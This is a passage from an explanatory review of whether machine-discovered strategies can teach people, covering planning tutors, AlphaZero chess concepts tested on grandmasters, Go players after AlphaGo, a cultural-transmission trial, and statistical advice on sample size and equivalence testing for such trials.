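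Flowcharts of this kind are also awkward to use, because the player has to think of a click and then check whether it is allowed. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second program that rearranges the logical rule into ordered steps with a stopping condition. For the map with large final rewards, the result amounts to "click hidden end points until you have seen them all or found the highest value". A small dictionary then replaces "end points" and "values" with terms from another task, such as "distant hotels" and "prices".

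In a first experiment, 42 people followed the strategy in 85 per cent of clicks when they had steps to read and in 69 per cent when they had a flowchart. A round took 21 seconds with the steps and 32 with the flowchart. The researchers wrote these steps by hand, replaced the conditions with colours and didn't tell participants that the numbers were rewards. The experiment therefore measured how well people follow instructions, and nobody could have learned to plan from it.

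The second experiment tested the automatic instructions in two more realistic tasks, with 54 people in the control group and 55 who received instructions. In one task, participants tried to choose the cheapest of three mortgages after revealing up to three interest rates. The instructions began, "Click the most long-term interest rates that you have not clicked yet." People with instructions chose the cheapest mortgage 81 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the control group. In the other task, planning a cheap road trip to a city with an airport, people with instructions averaged 276 points and the control group averaged 237.

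Both groups had the same number of rounds. The advice stayed in red at the top of the screen throughout, though everyone was free to ignore it. Becker and colleagues say that people may have followed the advice without understanding it, and that they didn't test whether anyone could use the strategy later without the advice.

### A tutor that grades every click

Callaway and colleagues used the computed values to run a tutor. After each click, the tutor compares the value of that click with the value of the best one available:

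```
loss = best Q − Q of the chosen click
```

In the small map, a player who sees +24 at A and moves there at once loses 29 − 24 = 5 points. A player who moves without revealing anything loses 19.5. The tutor then makes the player wait for two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss. The wait is scaled so that a player who moves without any planning waits 42 seconds. The tutor also highlights the locations the player should have clicked.

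Unlike a text, the tutor never states the strategy, so players have to infer it from corrections to particular clicks. But they practise the strategy as they learn it, and the tutor corrects each mistake immediately. The tutor works only where a computer can observe each step of the planning, whereas a text can be used anywhere and takes seconds to read.

In the main experiments, every group practised for ten rounds. One group had the tutor, another was told only whether its first move was right, and a third had no feedback. The researchers then tested everyone on new maps without feedback. On their scale, choosing routes at random scores 0 and the best strategy, or a close approximation to it, scores 100.

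| Test | People assigned (tutor / move feedback / none) | Tutor | Move feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of map | 50 / 50 / 51 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight map | 99 / 100 / 98 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight map, a day later | 101 / 99 / 97 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Map with equal reward ranges (also used in practice) | 60 / 58 / 61 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
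| Road trip | 233 / 235 / 242 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

These are good experiments by the standards of ultra-strong learning. People were tested without the aid on new maps, the comparison groups had practised as many rounds, and the benefit was still there the next day. About a sixth of the people in the delayed experiment didn't come back, but the proportion was nearly the same in each group, so dropping out probably didn't cause the difference.

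The tutored group spent longer practicing because the penalties added about ten seconds a round. In a sixth experiment, the researchers added waiting time to equalize practice time between the groups. The tutored group still scored 87.5, against 75.8 for people without feedback (p = 0.024). Waiting penalties alone (77.7) and highlighted corrections alone (71.8) did no better than no feedback, so people seem to need both a reason to change and a hint about how to do it.

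Feedback on moves probably failed because it was based on the full map, including parts the player had not revealed. A player could plan sensibly and still get a penalty because a hidden route turned out to be better.

On the first kind of map, tutored players began with an end point in 98 per cent of test rounds, compared with 66 per cent for players without feedback, and this accounted for the whole difference in scores. On the map with equal ranges, use of a sophisticated strategy close to the best one rose from 0.6 to 16.8 per cent. Even if every extra use had earned a perfect score instead of the untutored average of 59, that would explain only about 7 of the 18 points gained. Most of the gain must have come from simpler improvements, so an incomplete grasp of a complex strategy can help people, although Ai and colleagues had suggested that half-learned rules did harm in the Island Game.

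### How far the lesson travels

The flight map looks different from the practice map and needs longer routes, but the player still clicks on locations in a network. The road trip is a harder test of transfer. Participants typed the names of cities into a search engine to find hotel prices, and each search took time and cost money. Prices varied most in the cities with airports, where the trip had to end, so it was again best to look there first.

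The tutor's advantage over practice without feedback shrank to about 8 points (one-sided p = 0.023), and its advantage over feedback on moves was not significant. Tutored players checked an airport hotel first in 46 per cent of rounds, compared with 39 per cent in both of those groups. Between practice and test, the researchers encouraged this modest transfer by telling participants that the game was a metaphor for life and asking how its lesson could apply to planning a road trip. Callaway and colleagues accept that the result is probably an upper limit on the effect outside an experiment.

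In a further experiment, people kept using the taught strategy on maps where it had no particular advantage. They had learned the strategy, but apparently not when to use it. Callaway and colleagues think this problem needs solving before anyone uses such tutors for real decisions.

Training people on the decision they actually face would avoid the need for transfer. Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, tried this with a problem that a financial institution had faced. It had to choose a project when expert opinions cost money and some experts were more reliable than others. Exact calculation is impossible on this scale, so their program values each question to an expert as if the project had to be chosen immediately afterward. In the small map, the same approximation would value the first click at 17 points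 instead of 19.5, which is too low but still high enough to recommend clicking.

Heindrich and Lieder taught the resulting strategy to about 100 people and compared them with two control groups. The tutor significantly improved people's decision strategies, though the choices were simulated rather than a firm's real ones. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) describes a related tutor for maps that the player can only partly see.

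### Is a computed strategy a learned one?

Michie's three standards are for programs that learn from data. The program that calculates the value of each click instead receives a complete description of the task (the map, the possible rewards and the fee), and it would return the same answer however many rounds anyone played. Strictly, it fails even the weak criterion, which requires a learner to improve with more data.

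AI-Interpret has a better claim to count as machine learning, since it derives rules from recorded examples of good play. But more examples didn't reliably produce better rules. On the map with equal ranges, rules from 8 recorded rounds earned about 91 per cent of the best strategy's score, while rules from 128 rounds earned 75 per cent. This is partly because the program is designed to choose the simplest rule that scores well enough.

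For the people being taught, it makes little difference whether a machine found a strategy by calculation or from examples. Michie himself hoped to get teachable rules from Thompson's chess table, which a computer had also calculated from the rules of a game. The form of the teaching is a bigger obstacle to meeting the ultra-strong criterion. Callaway's tutor improved unaided performance but gave people no explicit rules, so it does not meet the requirement for symbols that the ultra-strong criterion inherits from the strong one. The flowcharts and written steps meet that requirement, but the experiments with them never tested people without the aid. Skirzyński and colleagues suggested adding flowcharts to tutors, and a trial of that combination with an unaided test could satisfy both requirements.

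Whether a machine calculates or learns does affect what the comparison group should know. When it learns from examples, the self-learning group studies the same examples, so when it calculates from a description of the task, the group should get that description. In the road-trip experiment, Callaway and colleagues deliberately didn't tell participants that airport hotels varied most in price, and they don't mention telling players the reward ranges in the other experiments. The tutor's corrections were based on those ranges, so part of its advantage may have come from information about the game that the other groups had to discover.

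Becker's road-trip experiment offers some evidence that the description alone isn't enough. Everyone read that one of the airport cities always had a $20 hotel, by far the lowest price. People without the written steps still made only 35 per cent of their early searches in airport cities, compared with 64 per cent for people who had them.

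## Learning from chess and Go programs stronger than any human

The planning researchers could teach the best strategy for their small maps because a program had calculated it. Chess and Go are far too large for that. The strongest programs for these games play better than any person, but they contain no rules a person could read. A teacher can show a student the programs' moves but often can't explain why the moves are good.

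John Roycroft faced an early version of this problem when he studied the chess endgame of two bishops against a knight. Ken Thompson's table held the right answer for every position but no reasons. The fifteen or so sample lines Roycroft studied are a tiny part of such a table, so what a student learns must depend heavily on which lines he sees. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues had a program choose the examples, then tested whether some of the world's best chess players could learn from them.

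### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which side is winning and which moves are promising, and a search then explores the promising moves further ahead. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers. Layer 19, one of two layers the researchers focused on, produces 16,384 numbers.

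Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. They assume that each concept corresponds to a set of weights, most of them zero, which turns a layer's list of numbers z into a single score, v · z. To find the weights v, they take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a worse line that its search also considered. They look for the smallest weights that give the preferred line the higher score at every step t:

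```
minimise    |v1| + |v2| + ... + |vd|
subject to  v · z_preferred(t) ≥ v · z_worse(t)   for every t
```

The inequality needs a margin in practice, because weights of zero would otherwise satisfy it. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, each line had two steps, and the margin was 1:

| Step | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 5) | (2, 0, −3) |
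| 2 | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 3, 2) | (2, −3, 0) |

The smallest solution is (0.5, 0, 0). The first number is 2 higher in the preferred line at both steps, so a weight of 0.5 is just enough. Ignoring the first number would require a weight of −1/3 on each of the other two, which adds up to more in absolute value. The concept is then whatever the first number represents, but the calculation doesn't show what that is.

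The researchers reverse the inequality for plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also add worse lines that branch off one or more moves later, which makes the weights less likely to reflect an accident of one comparison.

They then search for other positions in which the same weights separate the preferred line from a worse one, and turn each into a chess puzzle with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and keep attacking Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage.

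### Filtering out the useless and the familiar

The search for concepts starts from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, choose different best moves. Elo is the standard chess rating scale, and a 75-point gap means the stronger version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker. Using these positions directs the search towards ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. Many of the resulting concepts are still familiar or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues use two filters.

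The first stage tests whether another program can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's puzzles. The researchers train it to imitate the final version on some of the puzzles and test it on the rest. For comparison, they train the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned the concepts faster from the selected puzzles than from the random positions, and some gained as much from 50 passes through a small set as from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

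The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers run positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and find the main patterns in the numbers it produces for each set. They keep a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduce its weights better than the grandmasters' do, however many patterns the researchers use. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of a thousand candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

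Neither filter guarantees that a concept is both new to people and learnable by them. An earlier AlphaZero shares the final version's design and much of its training, so it may easily learn things that a person can't. The novelty test compares AlphaZero's games with human games, which only partly record what people know. Grandmasters may understand an idea from analysis but rarely get the chance to use it. The two sets of games also differ only modestly overall. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns and the grandmasters' games produced 7,857.

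Work on another chess network suggests why human concepts may be a poor guide to what strong programs have learned. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that the early layers of a grandmaster-strength network represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. This drop does not show that the deeper layers contain new concepts that people could use.

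### Four grandmasters and their scores

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the trial. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept in each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last stages. They didn't describe the concepts to the players or tell them which puzzles shared a concept.

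In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

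The overall scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players' scores went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. (The paper gives the last player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for a score of 7 of 16.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

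The paper's statistics make this gain look more certain than it is. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put it about seven standard errors above zero. But the change on each concept is a whole number of puzzles, and no set of whole numbers that fits the reported pattern has a standard error below about 0.32. The p-value would then be at least 0.02, even if the concepts are treated as independent, though each player studied several. Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

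A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who found a different move of almost equal strength got no credit, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero more directly than strength of play.

### What a comparison group would have shown

All four players improved, but they may have learned something more general than the concepts. A dozen solutions full of quiet retreats and odd sacrifices could teach anyone to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think top players are less open to it because they already look for non-obvious ideas. This is only partly reassuring, because before the lesson the players had no feedback on how often the natural move was wrong in this set. A one-line warning might have raised their scores as well. Differences in puzzle difficulty could also matter, because four puzzles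 per concept are too few for random allocation to even them out reliably.

The researchers' test on programs included a comparison that their human trial lacked. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the same lines of play and for the same time. This would have been the self-learning group, since it would have seen how AlphaZero plays but not the positions selected to teach the concepts. Any advantage for the grandmasters who studied the selected positions would then be the effect of teaching the concepts.

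Few people play at this level, but even four grandmasters were enough for a comparison. Each studied different concepts, so the researchers could also have tested each player, before and after studying, on puzzles from a concept that only another player studied. If players had improved equally on the concept they hadn't studied, that would have pointed to a general change in approach.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

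Go provides records of far more people, though under less controlled conditions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and a free program based on similar methods appeared early in 2017. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, such programs are now everywhere in serious study of the game.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move and after the program's own choice. Shin and colleagues define decision quality as

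```
100 − (win rate after program's move − win rate after player's move)
```

If the program's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 52, the score is 97. This measures skill more fairly than counting exact matches with the program, because a different move that is just as good loses no points.

Shin and colleagues conclude that superhuman AI "may have improved human decision-making", and that this came with more moves that nobody had played before. *Computers and chess masters* describes a separate analysis by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until the free program appeared. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. This is a substantial gain because a player makes dozens of moves in a game. Younger players improved considerably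 more than older ones.

Players normally can't consult a program at the board, so these scores measure comprehension more closely than scores from players who can see the machine's advice. But memorisation could also raise them. A player who has learned a program's opening by heart gets a perfect score for each of its moves, even if she understands none of them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match such a program's choices, and suggests that people are copying its solutions and keeping them.

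A move memorised from a machine also counts as novel if no person had played it before, so the rise in novelty doesn't by itself show that players understand the game better. Moves later in the game, in positions that neither player could have prepared, would be better evidence. If those moves had also improved, the players must have learned something they could apply to new positions. Improvement only in the opening would be useful to a professional, but much weaker evidence of understanding.

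The timing of the improvement suggests that the programs caused it, but training methods and the mix of players may have changed in the same years. The best evidence on the cause is a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, which *Computers and chess masters* also describes. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

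This makes a general trend in the game a less likely cause. However, soldiers may have had less time for any kind of practice, and finding a significant gain in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differed. The comparison also doesn't show whether the programs improved players' understanding or just gave them openings to memorise, since players without the programs had neither benefit.

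### A randomised trial with a simpler game

A trial published in August 2026 had the comparison group that the chess and Go studies lacked. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) taught people a strategy that a machine had found for a puzzle. The player makes ten moves through a network of points, and each link between two points is worth between −50 and 400. Only the links from the current point are visible. The tempting strategy is to take the best link available, which can earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. The best strategy accepts three early losses to reach a part of the network with the largest rewards:

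```
3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650
```

A small neural network found this strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. People almost never found it, because they avoided losses.

The researchers arranged 1,155 people into 30 chains of five generations, with eight players per generation. In half the chains, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. From the second generation onwards, people practised alone on two networks, then chose a player from the previous generation to learn from. They could see each candidate's average score but not whether it was a machine. They watched and repeated that player's moves on four networks, with no written explanation, and tried each network themselves afterwards. They then solved four new networks without help.

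In the chains that began with machines, people in the later generations averaged about 309 points more per network than their counterparts in the all-human chains. The advantage was about 405 points for those who could learn directly from a machine and 229 for those in the last generation, three human generations later. The best strategy lasted through every generation in nine of these 15 chains and died out in the other six. In the 15 all-human chains, one person out of 600 discovered it, and four others then learned it.

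This is strong evidence that people can learn a machine's strategy from examples and use it on new problems. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, both groups had the same amount of practice, and both could learn from other players. The experiment lacked only a group that studied the machine's own data. The neural network had played 20,000 practice rounds, too many for any participant to work through in a session of about 14 minutes.

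The strategy was also deliberately much simpler than AlphaZero's ideas. In pilot experiments, people found easy strategies without the machine's help, but couldn't learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. This independently supports Muggleton and colleagues' conclusion from the chemistry trial that machine teaching works for concepts that are hard to find but easy to apply. A grandmaster's chess concept may be hard to apply as well as hard to find, which would limit how much four examples can teach.

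### Do selected examples count as an explanation?

Michie required a learner to express its result in explicit symbols. AlphaZero's concept is a list of weights that the grandmasters never saw, and Brinkmann's neural network has no written rule either. On a strict reading, neither could meet the ultra-strong criterion, however much people learned from them.

The strict reading is useful in practice because people can check a rule before they rely on it. Even Schut and colleagues can describe the bishop concept only loosely, as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for longer-term goals, and they admit it isn't obvious what its puzzles have in common. If a grandmaster drew the wrong lesson, such as to sacrifice the queen whenever Black's pawn has advanced, nobody could correct it by consulting AlphaZero's version.

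Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, make a related case for symbolic methods in science, which search for a short equation to fit the data or to approximate what a neural network has learned. A simple law may be less accurate at first, but people can build on it, as they did when they added air resistance to Galileo's account of falling bodies. They also warn that explanations supplied after the fact can create a false sense of understanding.

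The more generous reading starts from the criterion's purpose, which is to make people better at a task. Chess coaches already teach with sets of puzzles on a theme, and a sequence of moves is at least explicit, even if the principle behind it isn't. Words can also mislead. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new chess idea will resemble old ones, because the available words belong to old ideas. Michie knew from his example of the typists how much skill people have that they can't put into words. The definition in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* also allows this reading.

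The strict reading matches what Michie wrote. But his scheme has no category for a program that teaches people without symbols, and the puzzle trial shows that such programs exist. It is clearer to report symbolic output and teaching separately than to call a set of chess positions "symbolic".

People may also put into words a rule that the machine doesn't state. In the chains that began with machines, between 30 and 50 per cent of participants in each later generation wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, although nobody had told them to. Brinkmann and colleagues didn't pass these notes on. If new participants did better after seeing only the notes, that would show that the people who learned from the machine had turned its discovery into a rule they could teach to others. The written rule might even teach better than the demonstrations. "Accept early losses to reach the big rewards"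 takes a few seconds to read, while at least half of those who had watched other players' moves didn't write down such a rule.

### Holding AI scientists to the same standard

The same choice between symbols and examples arises for programs that do research. King uses the term "AI Scientist" for a machine that forms hypotheses, tests them by experiment and revises them based on the results. He argues that developing such machines must include rigorous evaluation, and Michie's criterion could be one of the tests.

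His first robot scientist, Adam, is well suited to this standard. It studied the functions of yeast genes, stated competing hypotheses in logic, and chose experiments to decide between them. Geneticists can read these hypotheses, so researchers could test whether geneticists predict the outcomes of new experiments better after reading one than after studying the same data.

AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, is a less promising candidate. Its public database covers more than 200 million proteins, but Brinkmann and colleagues observe that, unlike AlphaGo's play, AlphaFold 2's discoveries have not so far given people new intuitions. A biologist can look up a protein's shape and use it without getting better at predicting shapes.

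A drug designer who needs the shape of a particular protein may have no reason to learn how to predict it, so failing the criterion doesn't make AlphaFold less valuable to them. The criterion matters more when scientists have to judge a machine's theory, extend it or notice where it fails. Testing whether scientists learn from the machine would be as awkward as testing grandmasters, because only a handful of people may know enough to learn from a discovery at the edge of their field, and they can't unlearn it for a second test.

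## Planning a new trial and judging its result

Few researchers test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counted 128 papers that did, about 0.7 per cent of a decade's work on explainable AI, and 13 of them did not report how many people took part. Many of the tests are small. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, and 21 of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. The trials of ultra-strong learning are better than this, and a new one could avoid most of their weaknesses with little extra effort if its researchers made a few decisions before recruiting anyone.

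### The people, the puzzle and the training time

A trial's result answers Michie's question only for the kind of people who took part, so the researcher should first decide whom to recruit and what they should already know. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials of AI's effects on people, advises measuring participants' knowledge of the subject and experience with AI before assigning them to groups.

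Experience with AI matters because people in an online trial can paste the examples into a chatbot and ask for the rule. If a fifth of the self-learning group does this and then scores as well as the machine-taught group, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth, and the trial needs about 1.56 (1/0.8²) times as many people to detect it. Holding the trial in a supervised room is a safer way to deal with this than hiding a trap for chatbot users in the web page.

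The puzzle must leave room for scores to rise or fall. If self-learners already get 95 per cent right, even a perfect explanation can add only five percentage points. If they are guessing, their scores have little room to fall, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation does harm. With yes-or-no questions, a self-learning average of 60 to 70 per cent leaves some room for both, and a disguised task, like the Island Game, can bring the average down to that range.

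A small pilot can check this and show how widely scores vary and how many people drop out, but it is too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably. With 12 people per group, the plausible range extends about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the estimated effect.

Researchers can also use the pilot to choose how long training lasts, preferably with self-learners only. If they try several lengths on both groups, they can pick the one that makes the explanation look most helpful.

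### Keeping the groups comparable

After a short baseline test, a computer should randomly assign each person to a group. In a trial of a few hundred people, it helps to split them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half first, then assign people within each half in small blocks, for example two of every four to each group. This keeps the groups similar in size and ability.

Assigning whole school classes is sometimes more practical than assigning individual pupils, but classmates resemble each other, so each extra pupil in a class adds less information. To correct for this, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the required number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the class size and ICC is the correlation between classmates' scores. With classes of 20 and a correlation of only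 0.05, the factor is 1.95.

Both groups should have the same amount of time and the same screens. In the sorting trial, people without explanations saw blank boxes, so they had nothing to read and may have realized that they were missing something. A true but useless text of the same length would be better.

The researcher then names one main outcome, such as the share of new cases that people get right after the material is taken away. The report should label all other outcomes as secondary.

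Exclusion rules need to be written in advance, because removing people after training can create a false effect. Suppose the explanation is worthless and both groups of 50 people average 12 out of 20. The text is so tedious that the five weakest readers in the taught group, who average 6, run over a time limit. If the researcher drops them, the taught group's mean rises to (50 × 12 − 5 × 6) / 45, or about 12.7.

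It is safer to screen people before assigning them, then analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, which trial researchers call an intention-to-treat analysis. If some exclusions are unavoidable, the paper should give the result with and without the excluded people.

A test straight after training can't show whether people will remember the rule a week later, so the researcher needs a second test with new questions. Some people won't come back for it. In the planning experiments by Callaway and colleagues, about a sixth had dropped out after one day. The researcher should therefore recruit extra people and check whether one group lost more than the other.

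### How many people?

The usual target is 80 per cent power, which means that if the explanation has the expected effect, four trials in five will find a statistically significant difference. Let d be the expected effect in standard deviations of people's scores. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level,

```
n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²
```

A result is significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84) for four trials in five to give a significant result.

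The guidelines recommend a stricter level of 0.5 per cent for new claims about AI, which replaces 1.96 with 2.81 and requires about 70 per cent more people:

| Expected effect (d) | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 107 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 167 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 666 |

The choice of d matters far more than the choice of level, and it is mostly a judgment. According to Naqvi and colleagues, teaching typically has an effect of 0.7 to 1.0 compared with no teaching, but only 0.1 to 0.3 compared with another active form of teaching. A comparison with self-learners who practise on examples with feedback is closer to the second case, although an explanation can have a much larger effect if almost nobody finds the rule alone. Without good earlier evidence, 0.3 to 0.4 is a sensible assumption, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized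 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests the same range.

Published effects are usually too large to use for planning. The same guidelines cite evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. The chemistry trial's effect was about 1.15 standard deviations, so someone repeating it might plan for half that, which takes about 50 people per group instead of 21.

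Two recent studies of explanations state how they calculated their sample sizes. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) assumed a conventional "medium" effect, calculated that it needed 53 people in each of six conditions, and recruited 320 in total. The calculation is clear, but calling an effect medium is no reason to expect it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used percentage points, which readers can judge more easily. It assumed that people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 17.3 points and calculated that 50 people per condition could detect a difference of 8.6 points.

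That figure is for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test with the same groups could detect a difference of about 9.7 points. Trials of ultra-strong learning should use two-sided tests, since explanations may also do harm.

### What the earlier trials could detect

The formula also works backwards. With groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is

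```
d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)
```

The figures below are this report's own calculations from the published group sizes. They assume one score per person and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

| Trial | People compared | Effect it could reliably detect | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 21 and 21 | 0.86 | 25% |
| Island Game | 29 and 29 | 0.74 | 33% |
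| Sorting, with and without explanations | 40 and 39 | 0.63 | 43% |
| Circuits, pipeline text and self-learning | 62 and 40 | 0.57 | 50% |

An effect of 0.4 would be well worth a few minutes' reading, but none of these trials had much more than a 50% chance of detecting it.

Small trials also overestimate the effects they do find. With 29 people per group, a difference has to be at least about 0.53 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.4, every significant benefit would therefore be an overestimate.

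A non-significant result often means only that the trial was too small, but researchers regularly treat it as evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76 to 85 per cent of such articles make this mistake, and that only 4 to 8 per cent explicitly mention that the study may have missed a real effect.

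*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* makes the same mistake when it concludes from non-significant tests that the pipeline's explanations "provide no advantage over self-learning". If the pipeline group had scored 0.05 standard deviations higher, the 90 per cent confidence interval for groups of 62 and 40 people would run from −0.28 to +0.38, which is compatible with a useful benefit or a moderate harm.

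### Showing that an explanation makes no useful difference

No trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but a large enough one can rule out any effect big enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.3 standard deviations, then tests separately whether the data rule out a benefit of 0.3 or more and a harm of 0.3 or more. If both tests are significant at the 5 per cent level, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −0.3 and +0.3.

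The imaginary circuit result fails this test because its interval extends to +0.38. It also isn't significantly different from zero, so it is inconclusive. If the same difference of 0.05 had come from 200 people in each group, the interval would have been −0.11 to +0.21, and the researcher could have concluded that the explanations made no difference large enough to matter.

Researchers have to choose the limit before they see the data, because choosing it afterwards often lets them get the answer they want. For example, the imaginary circuit result would count as equivalence if the limit were 0.5 instead of 0.3. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest asking what size of result would change practice. For a teacher, this might be the smallest gain that justifies the time students spend reading.

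Lakens calculates that 80 per cent power requires 70 people per group for a limit of 0.5, 108 for 0.4 and 191 for 0.3, if the true effect is zero.

Such tests are especially important for the cognitive window theory, because it predicts that some explanations, such as the one for one-move wins in the Island Game, will bring no benefit. That trial had 29 people per group, so ruling out even a benefit as large as half a standard deviation would have required the taught group to finish less than 0.07 standard deviations ahead.

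### How false findings arise

In the Island Game trial, Ai and colleagues kept only the 58 of 90 participants with middling scores. This is fair if researchers fix the cut-off in advance. But if an explanation has no effect, and a researcher tests both the full sample and the middling 64 per cent, then reports whichever result is significant, the chance of a false finding rises from 5 to about 8 per cent. Each further cut-off tested raises it again.

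Dropping people also wastes data. With all 90 people in two equal groups, the trial could have detected an effect of about 0.59 instead of 0.74. It would be better to keep everyone and adjust the final scores for the first ones. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment removes a quarter of the variance in the final scores, and a trial with 90 people could detect an effect of about 0.51.

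**Splitting the sample afterwards.** Suppose a trial finds nothing, and the researcher then divides people into strong and weak starters and into quick and slow readers. Four subgroups and three kinds of question give 12 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Any significant difference will also look large, because with 16 people in each arm only differences above about 0.7 standard deviations reach significance.

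A significant gain in only one subgroup does not show that the explanation helps that subgroup alone, though people often go on to claim this. Suppose strong starters gain 0.6 (p = 0.03) and weak starters gain 0.3 (p = 0.29), with each comparison between two groups of 25 people. The gains differ by 0.3, with a standard error of 0.4, which is almost no evidence that strong starters benefit more (p = 0.45).

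The proper test directly compares the gains of strong and weak starters, and it needs about four times as many people as a test of the overall effect. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* reports such a test for circuits, which found a difference (p = 0.021). However, the analysis was exploratory, and it grouped people by a score taken after the lessons.

**Testing several kinds of question.** With three independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0167. The Island Game's benefit for wins in two moves, at p = 0.028, would not be significant at that level. That result would have needed no correction if the researchers had named wins in two as their only main outcome beforehand. A trial that corrects for three main outcomes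 needs about a third more people than a trial with one.

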